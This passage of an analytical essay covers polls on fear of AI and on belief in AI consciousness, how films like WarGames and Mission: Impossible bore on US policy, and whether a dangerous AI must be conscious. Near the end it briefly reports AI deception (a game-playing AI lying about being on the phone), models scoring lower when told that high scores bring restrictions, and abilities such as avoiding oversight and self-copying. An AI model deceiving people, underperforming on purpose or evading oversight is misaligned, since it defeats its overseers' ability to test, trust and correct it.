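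Both answers can be sincere, since someone may think that AI will probably kill everyone and that nuclear war will probably do it first. But Anthis and colleagues' survey pushes its figure up, because many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and because it counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves people with no opinion out of the total. Elsey and Moss's question pushes its figure down, because it leaves out everyone who would have put AI second.

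The 2023 survey also found that 57.2% agreed humanity will be able to control powerful AI. That figure and the 47.9% who thought extinction likely add up to 105.1%, so at least 5.1% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and possibly many more did. These people might expect a government or a terrorist to use an obedient AI to kill everyone, or they might have answered quickly and agreed with each statement as it came.

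A poll about extinction is therefore a poor guide to how many people believe in anything like Skynet. It is more useful for tracking changes over time, if the pollster keeps the question the same.

### Hopeful stories that worried people

British people were uneasy about AI well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published *"Scary Robots"*, a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted hopes and fears about AI into four pairs. For the survey, the researchers described a common story about AI for each of the four hopes and four fears, and asked people how concerned and how excited each one made them.

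Only two of the eight stories, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it makes life longer, produced more excitement than concern. The other two that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal had classed as optimistic, one in which machines satisfy people's desires and one in which they give people power over others, caused more concern than excitement. This counts against the view that people fear AI because storytellers have given them so many villains, since people also worried about stories without one.

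*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) notes that a quarter of respondents to the British survey associated AI mainly with robots, which fits the complaint that films have given people the wrong picture. Respondents also felt powerless over how AI developed, and thought that governments and companies controlled it. That feeling may explain why the hopeful stories were received so badly, since a machine that gives its owners power over others appeals mainly to people who expect to be among the owners.

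### Experts and the public

A later study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. The table shows how likely the two groups thought some of these outcomes were, on a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen").

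| Within ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 |

The public rated every dramatic outcome as more likely than the experts did, but thought only some of the claims combined in *Delete* were likely. On average, Germans thought AI would probably escape human control but probably would not become conscious, regard people as a threat or destroy them. They thought surveillance and job losses were more likely than any of these outcomes. Because each person rated only 15 statements, the averages can't show how many people expected a loss of control without a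 hostile machine.

The experts' averages are imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so a typical statement had only about 25 expert ratings. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 50 points, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. Chance could then easily explain the 11-point gap on jobs, but not the 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity.

Brauner and colleagues also asked people to assume that each statement had come true and to rate how good or bad that would be, again from −100 to +100. The public gave the destruction of humanity an average of −43 and the supervision of private life −51. Hardly anyone can believe that surveillance is worse than human extinction, so this result suggests caution about the ratings. Some people may have refused to take the statement about humanity's destruction seriously, or avoided extreme ratings. Brauner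 and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

Pew found a similar divide in the United States, where it surveyed 1,013 AI experts alongside the public in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The figures for medical care were 84% and 44%. The two groups were much closer on elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect. Pew also found experts slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information (70% to 66%).

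The public may fear AI more than experts do for several reasons. Experts know more about how the systems work, but people who like AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and experts whose income depends on the technology have a reason to think well of it. Brauner and colleagues suggest that negative portrayals in the media may make the public more sensitive to risk. They did not ask people to explain their ratings, so their survey cannot test this.

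Experts are also less united on extinction than one might conclude from the figure of −76. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their survey set no time limit, whereas Brauner and colleagues asked about the next ten years, so a researcher could consistently report the danger in Grace's survey and dismiss it in Brauner's.

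The public's greater fear of AI compared with experts does not seem to come from expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and ordinary Americans to forecast particular advances in AI. Stanford HAI reports that when the two groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

### Who thinks AI is already conscious

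In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to other minds, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults whether sentient robots or AIs already exist. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 17% said yes, 45% said no, and 38% were not sure. About a fifth had said yes in 2023, so the spread of chatbots in between did not noticeably increase the number of believers. Headlines have claimed that most people believe AI is conscious, but the figure depends on how unsure someone can be and still count as a believer.

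The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) gives a much higher figure. It reports that the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds of people thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The psychologists asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale whose lowest point meant that it clearly had none. About a third chose that point. The other two-thirds include people who were nearly sure that ChatGPT feels nothing but chose a slightly higher point.

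Read this way, the two studies have fairly similar results. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 55% of people either said yes or were not sure. A third study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, 2025), asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers for probabilities. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by the end of 2024, and the median researcher gave 1%. For 2034, the medians rose to 30% and 25%. Most people seem to think a conscious AI is unlikely to exist now but is a serious possibility in the future.

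It is not clear that using chatbots makes people believe that chatbots are conscious. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people in Colombatto and Fleming's study who used such tools more often attributed more consciousness to them. However, the Sentience Institute also surveyed 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 64% had held a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample, yet only 11% thought that sentient AIs exist. They were also better educated and more liberal, which could have hidden an effect of using AI.

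The way a chatbot writes may affect whether people think it is conscious more than how often they use it does. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past made people more inclined to think the chatbot had experiences. Chatbot users can draw their own conclusions from its polite, apologetic replies, whereas viewers of *Delete* have to accept a talking network as part of the plot.

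### Whether believers are more afraid

A film like *Delete* encourages viewers to think that a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. If the public had absorbed this idea, people who think AI is already conscious should fear it more than people who don't. Pauketat and colleagues do not make that comparison. Their Prolific sample saw less of a mind in AI than their other sample did and felt slightly less threatened by it, as the idea predicts, but the two samples differed in so many ways that this is weak evidence.

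In the experiment with the invented AI called Corion, described in the previous section, people felt more threatened after reading that the AI was autonomous than after reading that it had feelings. Reading about its feelings mainly made them see more of a mind in it and care more about how people treated it. Reading that Corion had feelings also led people to assume it was autonomous, more than reading that it was autonomous led them to assume it had feelings. A conscious machine may therefore frighten people partly because they assume it will act on its own.

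Research on trust gives similar results, though distrust is not quite the same as fear. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate a language model's mental abilities and then make decisions with its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of experience took it slightly less often. The latter group may have feared the model, or may have thought that a system with feelings would give worse advice.

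People can also worry about harm to conscious AI itself. In the Sentience Institute's representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some of them may fear that it would harm people, while others may worry that people would mistreat it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) lists the suffering of AI systems among the main risks, along with humans' loss of power. Support for the ban therefore doesn't necessarily reflect fear of a robot uprising.

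### Japan, China and friendlier robots

Commentators often say that Japanese people like robots because they grew up with stories about helpful ones. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, is a robot child who protects people, and the robot cat Doraemon helps a schoolboy out of trouble. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in *Wired* in 2018 that the Shinto belief in spirits inhabiting objects made it easier for the Japanese to accept machines as companions. Others make a similar claim about China, and there is some evidence from its newspapers. Brauner and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American articles about the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often presented the program as no threat.

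Surveys show that attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in each country were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited. In the 2023 edition, only 23% of respondents in Japan said that AI products made them nervous, less than half the average for all countries.

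Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, asked 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Neither Japan nor China was among the eight, but South Korea was. The shares whose answers expressed worry were:

| Country | Worried |
|---|---|
| Canada | 33% |
| Australia | 31% |
| France | 31% |
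| United States | 30% |
| Brazil | 21% |
| South Korea | 14% |
| Nigeria | 11% |
| India | 9% |

South Koreans were less than half as likely as Americans to express worry, which fits the claim about East Asian stories. But Nigerians and Indians worried even less, and no one attributes that to stories like Astro Boy. The pattern looks more like a difference between richer and poorer countries, with South Korea as the exception. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, while people in rich ones may think first of losing their jobs. Kelley and colleagues suggest that South Koreans were less worried because they had so much everyday experience of the technology, and many mentioned voice assistants and home automation.

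The way Kelley and colleagues sorted the answers may also explain part of the Korean figure. They put any answer that mentioned robots, science fiction, Skynet or the Terminator under "futuristic", and counted it under "worrying" too only if it expressed concern or fear. South Korea had the largest futuristic group, at 38%. A Korean who answered only "Terminator" would not have counted as worried, even if she was. The samples from Brazil, India and Nigeria were online and mostly urban, and Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian panels tend to give the answers they think the researchers want.

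Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which Chinese people who followed the media more saw more benefits in AI but did not see more risks. They point out that government control of the media could explain this. If so, Chinese optimism might come more from the news than from fiction. Chinese fiction has hostile machines too. In *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), one of the most successful Chinese films of its year, a computer called MOSS concludes that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

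A direct test did not support the belief that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. In the 2000s, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and Americans were the most positive, despite having grown up with *The Terminator*. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not typical of the general public.

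Stories could still account for some of the difference between countries. But countries with different stories also differ in their economies, governments, religions and how people tend to answer surveys, so comparing national averages cannot isolate the effect of stories. Researchers would learn more by comparing people within Japan who grew up with different stories.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

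In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits.

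The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and false information. This is evidence against the idea that attention to one danger distracts people from the other. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

The experiments had enough participants to detect a fairly small fall in concern about immediate harms. If Hoes and Gilardi had divided the 10,800 people evenly among the four kinds of reading, each kind would have had 2,700 readers across the three experiments. By the formula in the previous section, that would be enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, less than half the smallest effect that Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer robots could reliably detect. A single experiment, with a third of the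 people, would have been less sensitive. Concern about immediate harms was also high, so it had plenty of room to fall.

However, the experiments tested the effect of reading a few headlines, which is very different from following two years of news about extinction or watching films throughout childhood. They also measured what people said soon afterwards, and a reader might still report the same concern about biased hiring software but spend the following week reading about rogue AI.

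The more serious limitation is that the charge of distraction concerns institutions as well as public feelings. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about other dangers, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days and a newspaper has only one front page, so time or space given to one danger is unavailable for another. To test whether institutions are being distracted, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and research grants.

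## Whether films have influenced governments

Even if films hardly change public opinion, they could affect policy by influencing a few powerful viewers. Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and journalists have credited both films with changing what the government did. Governments keep dated records, so these claims are easier to check than claims about how films affect public opinion.

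### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of unreleased games. He accidentally reaches a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The NORAD computer can't tell the game from reality and nearly launches American missiles.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and Reagan Library documents to reconstruct how Ronald Reagan responded to *WarGames*. Reagan watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his security advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could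 break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It ordered agencies to secure any system that handled classified information and gave the director of the NSA wide powers over how they did it. It also directed officials to start with computers connected to communications lines, the kind of connection the boy in the film uses to get in. Reagan had asked about the hacker, and the directive dealt with hackers and spies but not with the film's other danger, a computer in control of nuclear missiles.

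Some people in the government had worried about such break-ins for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, a think tank that advises the Pentagon, warned in 1967 that a skilled intruder could roam through a network and take secret files. In 1972, testers attacked a Defense Intelligence Agency system and took control of it from a remote terminal, according to *American Cryptology Book IV*, an internal history of the NSA. The Pentagon set up a computer security centre in January 1981.

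The NSA's historian explained NSDD-145 without mentioning *WarGames*. The historian attributed the directive to an old quarrel over which department should be in charge, Soviet interception of American communications, fear of computer break-ins, pressure from White House staff led by Kenneth deGraffenreid, and the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. But the same history dates Walker's arrest to May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive, so insiders looking back on a decision can evidently misidentify its causes too.

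A CIA memo of 7 September 1983, released with an early draft of the directive as *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes a small group that deGraffenreid had called together to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Its draft also covered computers, which the CIA official thought "significantly changes the scope".

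These dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group started work after the screening and added the subject Reagan had asked about. They also fit another explanation, because officials who had never heard of Reagan's question had good reason to add computers to the policy that summer. By late August, newspapers were reporting on the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers across the country. One of them, a 17-year-old *WarGames* fan called Neal Patrick, testified to the House Committee on Science and Technology that September, according to BRG's *Nervous System*.

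In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston recalls that congressional committees considering the first federal laws against hacking also watched clips from the film as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1985, Congress's auditors testified that NSDD-145 was broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended (GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*). This is weak evidence that the government would have arrived at the same policy without Reagan's question, because the subcommittee belonged to the committee that had heard Patrick, and its members probably knew about the film.

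Most of the resistance to the directive concerned the NSA's powers. In a comparison of the old and new policies, the CIA (1984) warned that agencies could lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to letting an agency set up to spy on foreigners oversee Americans' computers. In 1987 Congress passed a law that took responsibility for most civilian computer security away from the NSA.

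Reagan's question made senior officials give him an answer and probably led them to address the matter sooner, but they might well have written a similar directive anyway. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* claims more than the evidence supports when it calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. So does the Associated Press guide that ABC News carried, which treats the link as settled.

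Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Reagan's screening of *WarGames*, told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and that they did not change his policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that Reagan had thought about *WarGames* afterwards. The Reagans showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, so they must have seen hundreds over eight years, but writers have connected only a few with any policy.

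The film brought Reagan a warning that the Pentagon had neglected for sixteen years. Its most useful information came from Ware. One of the screenwriters, who lived near RAND, asked him whether an outsider could really telephone a NORAD computer. Ware had helped design its software, and he said that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Vessey's staff later passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and old friend of Ware's.

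David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this the "WarGames Effect". Scientists advise filmmakers partly to draw attention to neglected dangers. Kirby told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously. ITIF, however, used *Armageddon* as an example of why politicians should not take guidance from Hollywood. Both views can be right, because a film can bring a subject to politicians' attention and experts can then tell them to ignore its plot.

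### *Mission: Impossible* and President Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required the leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Not long before, he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film about a rogue AI called the Entity.

The link between the film and Biden's order comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed told the Associated Press that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) says the film inspired Biden's policy "in part", and Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" him to sign the order. The columnist Taylor Millard suggested, presumably as a joke, that no other executive order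 had ever been "inspired by Tom Cruise". Reed, as these writers quote him, doesn't say that the film inspired the policy or the order, and he allows that Biden may have been worried before he saw it.

Reed was in a good position to know, since he led the work on the order, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. But he was also publicising the order that week, and a story about a president alarmed by a Tom Cruise film was likely to attract attention. He said other things had also impressed and alarmed Biden, including fake AI images of Biden and his dog, and programs that can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

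The White House was already preparing the order by the time the film could have had much effect. It had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden met the heads of AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, he announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and his staff said they were developing an executive order. The European Union had proposed its own AI law in 2021, which nobody has attributed to a film.

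The order's contents show little sign of the film's influence either. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described safety standards for industry and new protections for consumers. The rules on labelling AI-generated content have more to do with the fake pictures of Biden's dog than with the Entity. The closest match is the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model, which includes models that could evade human control through deception. The Entity does that, but AI researchers had been writing about the possibility for years.

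A year later, federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. Some of the work continued, including that of the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out the order. Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

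### The name "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to decide whether to avoid the films or use them, and at first the films hindered them. Newspapers had been illustrating the subject with film robots since at least 2007. In 2009, a group of scientists and philosophers who wanted limits on such weapons organised and asked disarmament charities for help. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter explains that the charities refused because they feared they would appear to have taken the issue from science fiction. Their refusal is good evidence for Eden's view that films can make a real danger look silly, and the films may have delayed the campaign by several years.

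Human Rights Watch changed approach in 2012 with the report *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. In Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014), the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that Human Rights Watch had chosen the words "to be provocative and get attention", and that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot". Another campaigner, Marc Garlasco, compared the choice to a *Game of Thrones* character's advice that if people call you a name, you should wear it as armour. The campaigners expected people to mention the Terminator anyway, so they thought it better to get the subject out of the way and move on to the laws of war.

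Opponents of the campaign accused it of scaremongering at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, attended by delegates from 87 countries. The roboticist Ronald Arkin said the campaign relied on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his talk with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons. Carpenter, who took photographs at the meeting, reports that only opponents of the campaign mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor, to make the campaigners' case look like fantasy.

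The charge of scaremongering therefore fits the campaign's name better than its arguments, which were about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible if it makes a mistake. In *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*, an Irish Times columnist supported a ban but feared that the name fixed the issue in people's minds as a joke. The term "killer robot" was also vague. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that backed the campaign, used it to mean a robot that decides to use lethal force without a human, while Human Rights Watch included robots that use any kind of force against people.

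It is hard to show that the name "killer robots" changed any government's policy. In Carpenter's survey, it made no significant difference to public opinion, and by the end of 2025 more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. The Pentagon issued its first policy on these weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, but it would have started writing the policy long before then.

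### Skynet in Washington

American politicians still use the *Terminator* films both to demand rules on AI and to dismiss fears about it. In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill and afterwards said she hadn't known about that provision. In June she said she would not vote for the development of Skynet. Her main complaint was that the bill took power from the states, which has little to do with the films. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, but state governors and child-safety groups had also fought it, so there is no reason to attribute the vote to the films.

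David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used the same film to make the opposite case. On a podcast that autumn, he said the danger was *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. He was worried about AI that distorts the truth to suit the people in power, as the government in George Orwell's novel does when it rewrites history.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a degree in AI, complained in 2023 about how much time he spent telling colleagues that the main danger wouldn't be evil robots with red lasers for eyes. If he was right about his colleagues, some lawmakers think of AI in terms of films. But Greene and Sacks each seem to have already held a political position and chosen a film to express it.

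### Content, attention or words

A film could affect policy by supplying the policy's content, drawing attention to a problem, or giving people words for a view they already hold. Each would leave different evidence in the records.

| What the film supplied | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Content | A measure that resembles the plot and that no official or expert had proposed before |
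| Attention | Existing warnings that leaders had neglected, followed by questions and meetings soon after a screening |
| Words | The same policy or argument before and after, with names from the film added |

None of these cases shows a film supplying content. *WarGames* is a fairly good example of a film drawing attention, because Ware had given his warnings sixteen years earlier and Vessey had a week to answer the president. *Mission: Impossible* may have added to Biden's worry, but he was already paying attention to AI. The campaigners and Greene took words from films. The campaigners also hoped those words would attract attention, so supplying words and drawing attention can overlap.

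Better records could change these judgements. A draft of NSDD-145 from before June 1983 that already covered computers would be strong evidence against the influence of *WarGames*, while a note from Vessey's or Latham's staff asking deGraffenreid to act on Reagan's question would be strong evidence for it. For Biden's order, historians would need the date of the screening and the drafts from before and after it. If the passage about models that evade human control appeared only in the later drafts, the case for the influence of *Mission: Impossible* would be stronger than it is now.

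## Whether a machine must be conscious or malicious to be dangerous

President Biden's order defined a potentially dangerous model without mentioning consciousness or hatred. In *Delete*, a conscious, hateful AI that nobody made appears almost overnight and loses to a second AI. Most of these assumptions are doubtful, and a machine could do great harm without any of them being true.

### What the internet does and what training does

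The internet moves data between machines. When someone sends a photograph, her computer divides it into packets and labels each with an address. Devices called routers read the address and pass the packet on, and the receiving computer reassembles the photograph. Routers can send packets around a broken cable, but nothing in this process checks whether the network as a whole is getting better at chess, persuasion or launching missiles, or changes the network if it isn't.

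Developers produce capable AI by repeating that kind of check and change billions of times. A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. Suppose the training program gives it the words "The capital of France is", and the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 1%. The program calculates the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 4.6. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make "Paris" more probable, and moves on to the next piece of text. When the probability of "Paris" reaches 90%, the error is about 0.1. After training on trillions of words, the model has learned much that helps it predict text, including facts, grammar and some ability to reason.

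The first of *Delete*'s six claims is that a dangerous AI arises from the network without anyone planning it. The claim therefore leaves out anything that would play the role of training, as natural selection did for the brain. An AI that somebody had trained could still spread across the internet, as Skynet does in the third *Terminator* film, but people would have made it.

### Whether the internet could be conscious

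The neuroscientist Christof Koch has taken the idea of a conscious internet more seriously than most scientists. In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever "Wake Up"?* (2012), he estimated that the internet's several billion computers, with hundreds of millions of transistors each, had about 10<sup>18</sup> transistors in total, a thousand times the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain. "Even today it might 'feel like something' to be the Internet," he said.

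The numbers alone are weak evidence of consciousness. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked on Science 2.0 why ecosystems are not conscious if complexity is all it takes. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, told Slate that the internet had the right sort of connectivity but its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". Brains have connections that evolved for particular purposes, and he saw no reason why a network built for other purposes should share enough of their features to be conscious. The physicist Sean Carroll thought the internet could have a brain's computing capacity but saw nothing that would push it towards consciousness.

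Koch is a leading supporter of integrated information theory (IIT), which his fellow neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if someone split it up. The amount is called Φ (phi). A much simplified example uses two lamps, A and B:

- **Each lamp copies the other every second.** Someone who knows the state of both can predict their next state exactly. If she cuts the wire from A to B and lets B switch at random, B's next state becomes a coin toss, so the cut destroys one bit of information. Cutting the other wire does the same.
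- **B copies A, and A obeys a switch on the wall.** Nothing runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction destroys nothing.

The cut that makes the least difference determines the score, so the first pair scores one bit and the second scores zero. The real calculation is far more complicated, but it also gives a Φ of zero for any network in which signals travel only forwards.

Tononi and Koch (2015) applied integrated information theory to the internet in an endnote. If each computer counted as a single element and made the others more or less likely to be on, people could in principle arrange them into a system with a high Φ, though this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now". If the elements are transistors, each depends on only a few others, so a single computer would probably break down into many tiny systems, and so would a network of computers. The theory also holds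 that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation affect each other much less than the parts of each brain do, so they have two separate minds and do not form a third.

Three years after Koch's remark, his own theory gave it hardly any support. The theory gave even less support to his comparison of transistors with synapses because, as Tononi and Koch point out, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes nothing to consciousness.

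IIT may be wrong. It implies that a light sensor with a one-bit memory has a minimal experience and, according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), that a lattice built from a single kind of logic gate could be more conscious than a human being. Other arguments would make an internet mind more likely. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, sees no principled reason to deny that something spread out in space can have a mind if its parts share enough information. But even if the United States is conscious, its citizens have never had to defend themselves against it as a separate agent, and a conscious internet might be just as inactive.

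Koch did not expect a conscious internet to be hostile either. He told Slate that the internet was like a newborn baby and might have none of our survival instincts, because it did not evolve among predators. Even if he is right, his description fits Clarke's telephone network and does not explain the hostility of the villain in *Delete*.

### Abilities nobody planned

Real AI does develop some abilities that nobody planned. Koch wrote in *Scientific American* that even experts were surprised that a task as simple as predicting the next item in a string of text or code could produce so much apparent intelligence. Developers choose the text, the objective and the amount of computing power, but they do not choose each ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers cannot fully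 predict or control how a model will behave.

This is a serious problem, but it differs from the one in *Delete*. A company that finds an unexpected ability in its model knows that the model exists, stores the weights on its own computers and can test the model before selling it.

Unplanned abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly when they have been improving for some time. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent:

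| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In 2023, after other researchers had reported that large language models acquire abilities abruptly, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this appearance depends on how the models are scored. A model scored only on completed tasks looks useless and then, a version or two later, very good, while scoring each step shows steady progress. Many of the jumps disappeared when they used a finer measure.

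The second claim in *Delete*, that there is no series of weaker systems to learn from, is false of AI so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is roughly a threefold increase per year. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at about four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase per year.

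They could still be surprised. Progress could speed up sharply if AI systems took over designing their successors, as Good and Vinge expected. A company might also keep its best system to itself for months. Tests could give false reassurance too, because in some experiments models have scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. So the claim could come true later, although it would probably require a laboratory and many warnings that people had ignored.

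### Acting without feeling

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought people worried about AI because they did not appreciate how hard it is to build "sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks may have been right about the difficulty, but a machine would not need both sentience and volition to be dangerous. It would have to be an agent, though it's much harder to see why it would need to be sentient.

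A navigation program can choose a route without experiencing a traffic jam. It needs only a map, a way to estimate how long each route will take, and a rule that ranks shorter journeys above longer ones. A more capable agent has a better picture of the world, more accurate predictions and more kinds of action to choose from, but its calculations do not require conscious experience either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that might let an AI escape human control and defines them all by their observable results, without assuming that the system is conscious. They include planning, deception, persuasion, avoiding oversight and making copies of itself. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs. One game-playing AI excused its failure to answer another player by claiming to be "on the phone with [its] girlfriend".

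A machine's abilities would still be what made it dangerous even if some of them required consciousness. Human beings act on pain and fear, and some abilities may be impossible without those feelings. If so, developers who built those abilities would also be building consciousness, perhaps without meaning to.

### Where theories of consciousness disagree about machines

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness into five levels, according to what experience depends on in each theory. The team, whose members disagree about which theory is right, includes researchers at Google DeepMind and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how a chatbot fares at each level.

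| What consciousness depends on | A present-day chatbot |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | does well, since it talks like a person |
| How the system processes information | uncertain |
| How its physical parts act on one another, as in IIT | does badly on ordinary computers |
| The processes that keep a living body going | does badly |
| A body's continual exchange with its surroundings | does badly |

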